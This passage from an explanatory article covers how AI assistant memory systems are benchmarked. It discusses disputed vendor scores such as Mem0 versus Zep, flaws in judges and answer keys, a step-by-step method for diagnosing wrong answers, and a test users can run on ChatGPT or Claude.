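| LoCoMo | About 68% (Mem0, 2025) | 94.7% |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | 33.6 (best in the original paper, 2025) | 64.1 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | 26.6 (best in the original paper, 2025) | 59.8 |

None of the 2026 scores is for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The scores are also high in large part because the answering models have improved, and two of the tests are no longer very hard. LoCoMo's conversations are so short that *Reglos* (2026) gives the model the entire history and notes that its LoCoMo scores "measure the reader and the prompt". In *HEAMS* (2026), a model with the full history answered about 94% of LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 89% for HippoRAG, the best of three memory systems.

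Longer histories mainly reduce accuracy on questions that need several pieces of evidence. MemStrata correctly answered 123 questions about a single remark by the user or the assistant on LongMemEval-S, and 122 on the version with 1.5 million tokens. The losses were mostly on questions that combine several chats or depend on dates.

### Why makers' scores are hard to compare

Makers of memory systems usually test their own products with settings of their choice. Wang lists their best published scores as of September 2026 and the results from OmniMemEval, in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions for every system:

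| System | LoCoMo, maker's best | LoCoMo, re-evaluation | LongMemEval-S, maker's best | LongMemEval-S, re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 94.7% | 63.8% | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 77.7% | 94.4% | 56.0% |
| Hindsight | 92.0% | 82.0% | 94.6% | 72.2% |
| EverMemOS | 93.1% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| MemOS | 88.8% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The two sets of scores for MemOS are identical because its best published results come from OmniMemEval. This suggests that its developers were involved in the re-evaluation, so there is reason for some caution about its lead.

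A stronger answering model can raise a score without any change to the memory. Zep used GPT-5.4 for its best LoCoMo result and Mem0 used GPT-5. When Wang replaced GPT-4.1 mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the Mnemon system, accuracy on LongMemEval-S rose by 9.6 points with the same stored records. But EverMemOS's LoCoMo score fell by ten points even though its makers had also used GPT-4.1 mini, so the model doesn't explain every gap.

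Systems also give the model very different amounts of text. For each LongMemEval-S question, Mnemon supplies about 3,800 tokens and MemStrata up to 24,000, which is over a fifth of the history. In OmniMemEval, Mem0 supplied about 900 tokens, compared with roughly 7,000 in Mem0's own tests, and Zep supplied 117,000, more than the average history contains. Settings like these may have put some products at a disadvantage, or made them look less efficient than they are.

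Models used as judges can accept wrong answers. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and submitted them to the usual judge, GPT-4o mini. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with wrong names and dates but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that had the right topic but none of the details. A system that finds the right conversation but misses the fact could therefore score too well.

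For ordinary answers, the choice of judge seems to matter less. When *EvalMem* (2026) replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-4o as the judge, LoCoMo scores changed by at most 0.6 points and the ranking of seven systems stayed the same. The judge's instructions matter too. Zhou and colleagues had to correct BEAM's released judge prompt because it left out the question.

The answer keys also contain mistakes. Penfield Labs found 99 wrong answers in LoCoMo's key, or 6.4%. One names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. *LazyMem* (2026) reports that a manual check found a similar rate, with 19 errors in 314 questions. A perfect system would score about 93.6% on LoCoMo if the judge followed the original key strictly. Any higher score must include wrong answers that match the key's mistakes, or correct answers that the judge accepted even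 though the key disagreed.

Some headline figures may not measure accuracy. Supermemory (2026) advertises 97% on LongMemEval-S but labels the figure "Recall@20 with aggregation". The re-evaluation measured Supermemory's accuracy at 66.1%.

Small leads are weak evidence that one system is better than another. The 0.73-point gap between Agent Zero Memory and the next system in its comparison is fewer than four questions out of 500. Two identical runs of an earlier version of Mnemon differed by up to 2.6 points.

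### Mem0 against Zep

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their company's product with others on the LoCoMo benchmark. In their tests, Zep scored 65.99% and Mem0's best version scored about 68%. According to Atlan's *zep vs mem0*, Zep responded by reporting its own score as 84%. Mem0 recalculated that as 58.44%, alleging that Zep had wrongly included the questions meant to test refusal. Zep then reported a score of 75.14%.

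In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep admits that it miscalculated its earlier score but maintains that Mem0 had set up Zep incorrectly. Mem0 had given both speakers the user role, so Zep probably treated them as one person whose identity changed with every message. Mem0 had also put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep reads. Zep adds that pasting in the whole conversation scored about 73% in Mem0's own tests, higher than Mem0's product.

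Both sides were partly right. Zep admitted its arithmetic error in its correction, and the setup faults it described there could easily lower a score. OmniMemEval didn't settle the dispute, since Mem0 did better on LoCoMo and Zep on LongMemEval-S.

Zep and Mem0 have continued the argument with newer versions. Zep's *The mem0 alternative* gives 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0 on LoCoMo, but Mem0's *ai memory benchmarks in 2026* reports that third-party tests put Zep at 75.1%. That figure matches Zep's own corrected score from 2025, so it is probably an old result. Published LoCoMo scores for Zep now range from 58% to 95%. A developer choosing between the two would learn more by running both on the same conversations, with the same answering model, text limit and judge.

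### What invented conversations leave out

Test questions usually make it obvious that the past matters, but real messages rarely do, as Behnam and colleagues found with the companion-app chats. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tries to address this with indirect questions. In one, a user who mentioned a goal much earlier asks whether to start a popular new TV series. A good reply depends on noticing that the series would conflict with the goal, which the question doesn't mention.

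Some questions, such as how much paint is left after several purchases and touch-ups, depend on a long series of changes. *MemDerive* (2026) tests these questions. Four memory systems answered 73% to 93% of questions correctly when the answer depended on one event, but 15% to 27% when it depended on ten or more. Mem0 beat BM25 keyword search on LongMemEval, 84.0% to 78.6%, yet BM25 beat all four systems on MemDerive. A good LongMemEval score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can keep a running total.

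LongMemEval's filler chats also seldom include anything like the sister's paint code or the old shopping list. The standard tests let a system search the whole history, so they can't reveal faults caused by project boundaries or deleted chats. The successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), tests agents that work on websites, so it doesn't cover these cases either.

A developer should therefore add questions based on real chats, with the users' permission, and include some messages that need no memory.

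### Tracing a wrong answer

Before looking for a fault, a developer should confirm that the answer is wrong. For LazyMem, three people rechecked every label from the automatic judge before anyone assigned errors to particular steps. If the answer is wrong, the developer can go through the steps in order:

1. Is the fact stored? Search the transcripts for "W-140", then search the text of the indexed passages. If the transcript has the code and no passage does, the fault is in cutting, extracting or updating.
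2. Was there a search? Check the log for a tool call and read the query. If there was none, the fault is in the decision to search.
3. Was the evidence passage in the top k? If not, find its actual rank. At rank 14, a reranker or a larger k might be enough. At rank 900, the query, the passage or the embedding needs work. Running an exact search shows whether the index is to blame.
4. Was the passage in the prompt? Read the exact text that the model received. A length limit may have removed the passage or cut off the code.
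5. Does the model answer correctly from that passage alone? If so, other text in the prompt probably misled it. If not, the passage may lack context, or the model may have misread it.

For the paint question, steps 3 to 5 have to cover both the March and May passages.

Raising k can replace one fault with another. In EvalMem, complete misses became rarer as the program fetched more candidates, but the key fact more often ranked below fifth or came with too much irrelevant text.

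A model can deny having a memory that is in its prompt. The forum post *my system denied having memories even though they were* describes one such case among 88. Its author suggests that the model may have overlooked the memories at the end of a long prompt, or may not have treated inserted text as something it remembered. The user would see the same denial if no search had run, so the developer has to read the prompt to find out whether the memories were there.

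### Where 100 questions go wrong

Counting failures at each step shows which repair is worth making first. In this invented run, every question has an answer in the user's past chats, and "found" means that all the evidence reached the prompt:

| Step | Questions that passed | Lost at this step | Extra right answers if only this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stored | 95 of 100 | 5 | About 3 |
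| Search made | 90 of 95 | 5 | About 4 |
| Evidence found | 72 of 90 | 18 | About 16 |
| Answered correctly | 63 of 72 | 9 | 9 |

The largest loss, 18 questions, is in retrieval. A better answering model would recover at most 9 questions, raising the score from 63 to at most 72. With perfect retrieval, the model would have all the evidence for 18 more questions. It now correctly answers 63 of the 72 questions for which it has all the evidence, or 87.5%, so it would get about 16 of the 18 right, raising the score to about 79. The true gain could be smaller, because questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to answer.

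The last column assumes that the later steps work as well for the recovered questions as for the others, so perfect storage would recover 5 questions but add only about 3 right answers.

A hundred questions are enough to suggest which step to fix first, but not to prove it. If retrieval and answering caused equally many errors, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight. The developer should also count right answers that the assistant gave without retrieving the evidence, such as lucky guesses or facts from a profile. Otherwise these answers could make the search look better than it is.

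### A test that any user can run

A user can't read the logs of ChatGPT or Claude but can repeat Wu and colleagues' 2024 experiment on a small scale:

1. Invent ten harmless facts that nobody could guess, such as a suitcase tag that reads K-58. Keep the list outside the assistant. Avoid health and politics, which Claude doesn't save in memory by default.
2. Mention each fact in passing in a separate chat about something else, without asking the assistant to remember it. Let the assistant supply one or two, for instance by suggesting names for a sourdough starter and getting the reply "the second one".
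3. A few days later, change three of the facts in new chats. One message might read, "I've put a new tag on the suitcase, K-85. How heavy can it be for the train?"
4. Wait at least two days, so that background updates can finish. Waiting several weeks, with plenty of other chats in between, is a better test of search, because a product may supply recent chats automatically.
5. Ask directly about each fact, for example, "What's on my suitcase tag?"
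6. Ask a few questions indirectly. If one planted fact is a promise not to fly this year, ask for ideas for a week away. Ask again with memory off, since the model might have suggested trains anyway.
7. Ask about things that never came up, such as "Which violin teacher did I choose?" The assistant should say that it found nothing.

Each question needs its own new chat, because the answer to one could help the assistant answer the next. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat that can read memories doesn't create new ones. An unrelated question, such as how tides work, can test for overuse of memory, which has occurred if the reply mentions the suitcase.

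Ten questions give only a rough score. If the assistant gets eight right, its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The kinds of mistakes it makes are more informative. An assistant that gets the unchanged facts right but gives K-58 for the suitcase has trouble with updates.

When an answer is wrong, the user can confirm that the transcript exists by finding the old chat with the product's history search. A tool call or source link shows that the assistant looked something up, but a missing link doesn't prove that it didn't. The user can then paste the old exchange into a chat with memory off and ask again. If the answer is now right, the model can read the evidence, and the fault was probably in an earlier step or in the other text the model received the first time.

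The same checks work for problems that come up in everyday use:

| What the user sees | Likely step | Check that helps confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "You never mentioned that," with no visible search | Decision to search | Ask the assistant to search past chats for the topic |
| "You never mentioned that," after a visible search | Query or ranking | Ask for another search using a distinctive word from the old chat |
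| An outdated answer with a link to a real chat | Retrieval or updating | Search the history for the old code and read the later chats |
| The right chat linked, but the wrong detail given | Passage cutting or reading | Paste the relevant exchange into a chat with memory off and ask again |
| The bedroom colour instead of the hall colour | Ranking | Ask again with the room and rough date |
| A code that appears in no chat | Failure to abstain | Search the history and memory page for that exact code |
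| A total that is too low | Fixed number of results | Ask for a list one month at a time, then add it up |
| A fact available in one project but not outside it | Project boundary | Ask the same question inside and outside the project |
| Everything before a certain date missing | Index or change of embedding model | Ask about several older chats; a developer can check which model embedded them |
| A deleted fact that comes back | Deletion | Look for copies on the memory page and in later chats |
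| The hall paint mentioned in unrelated replies | Use of the profile or retrieved text | Ask the same question with memory off |
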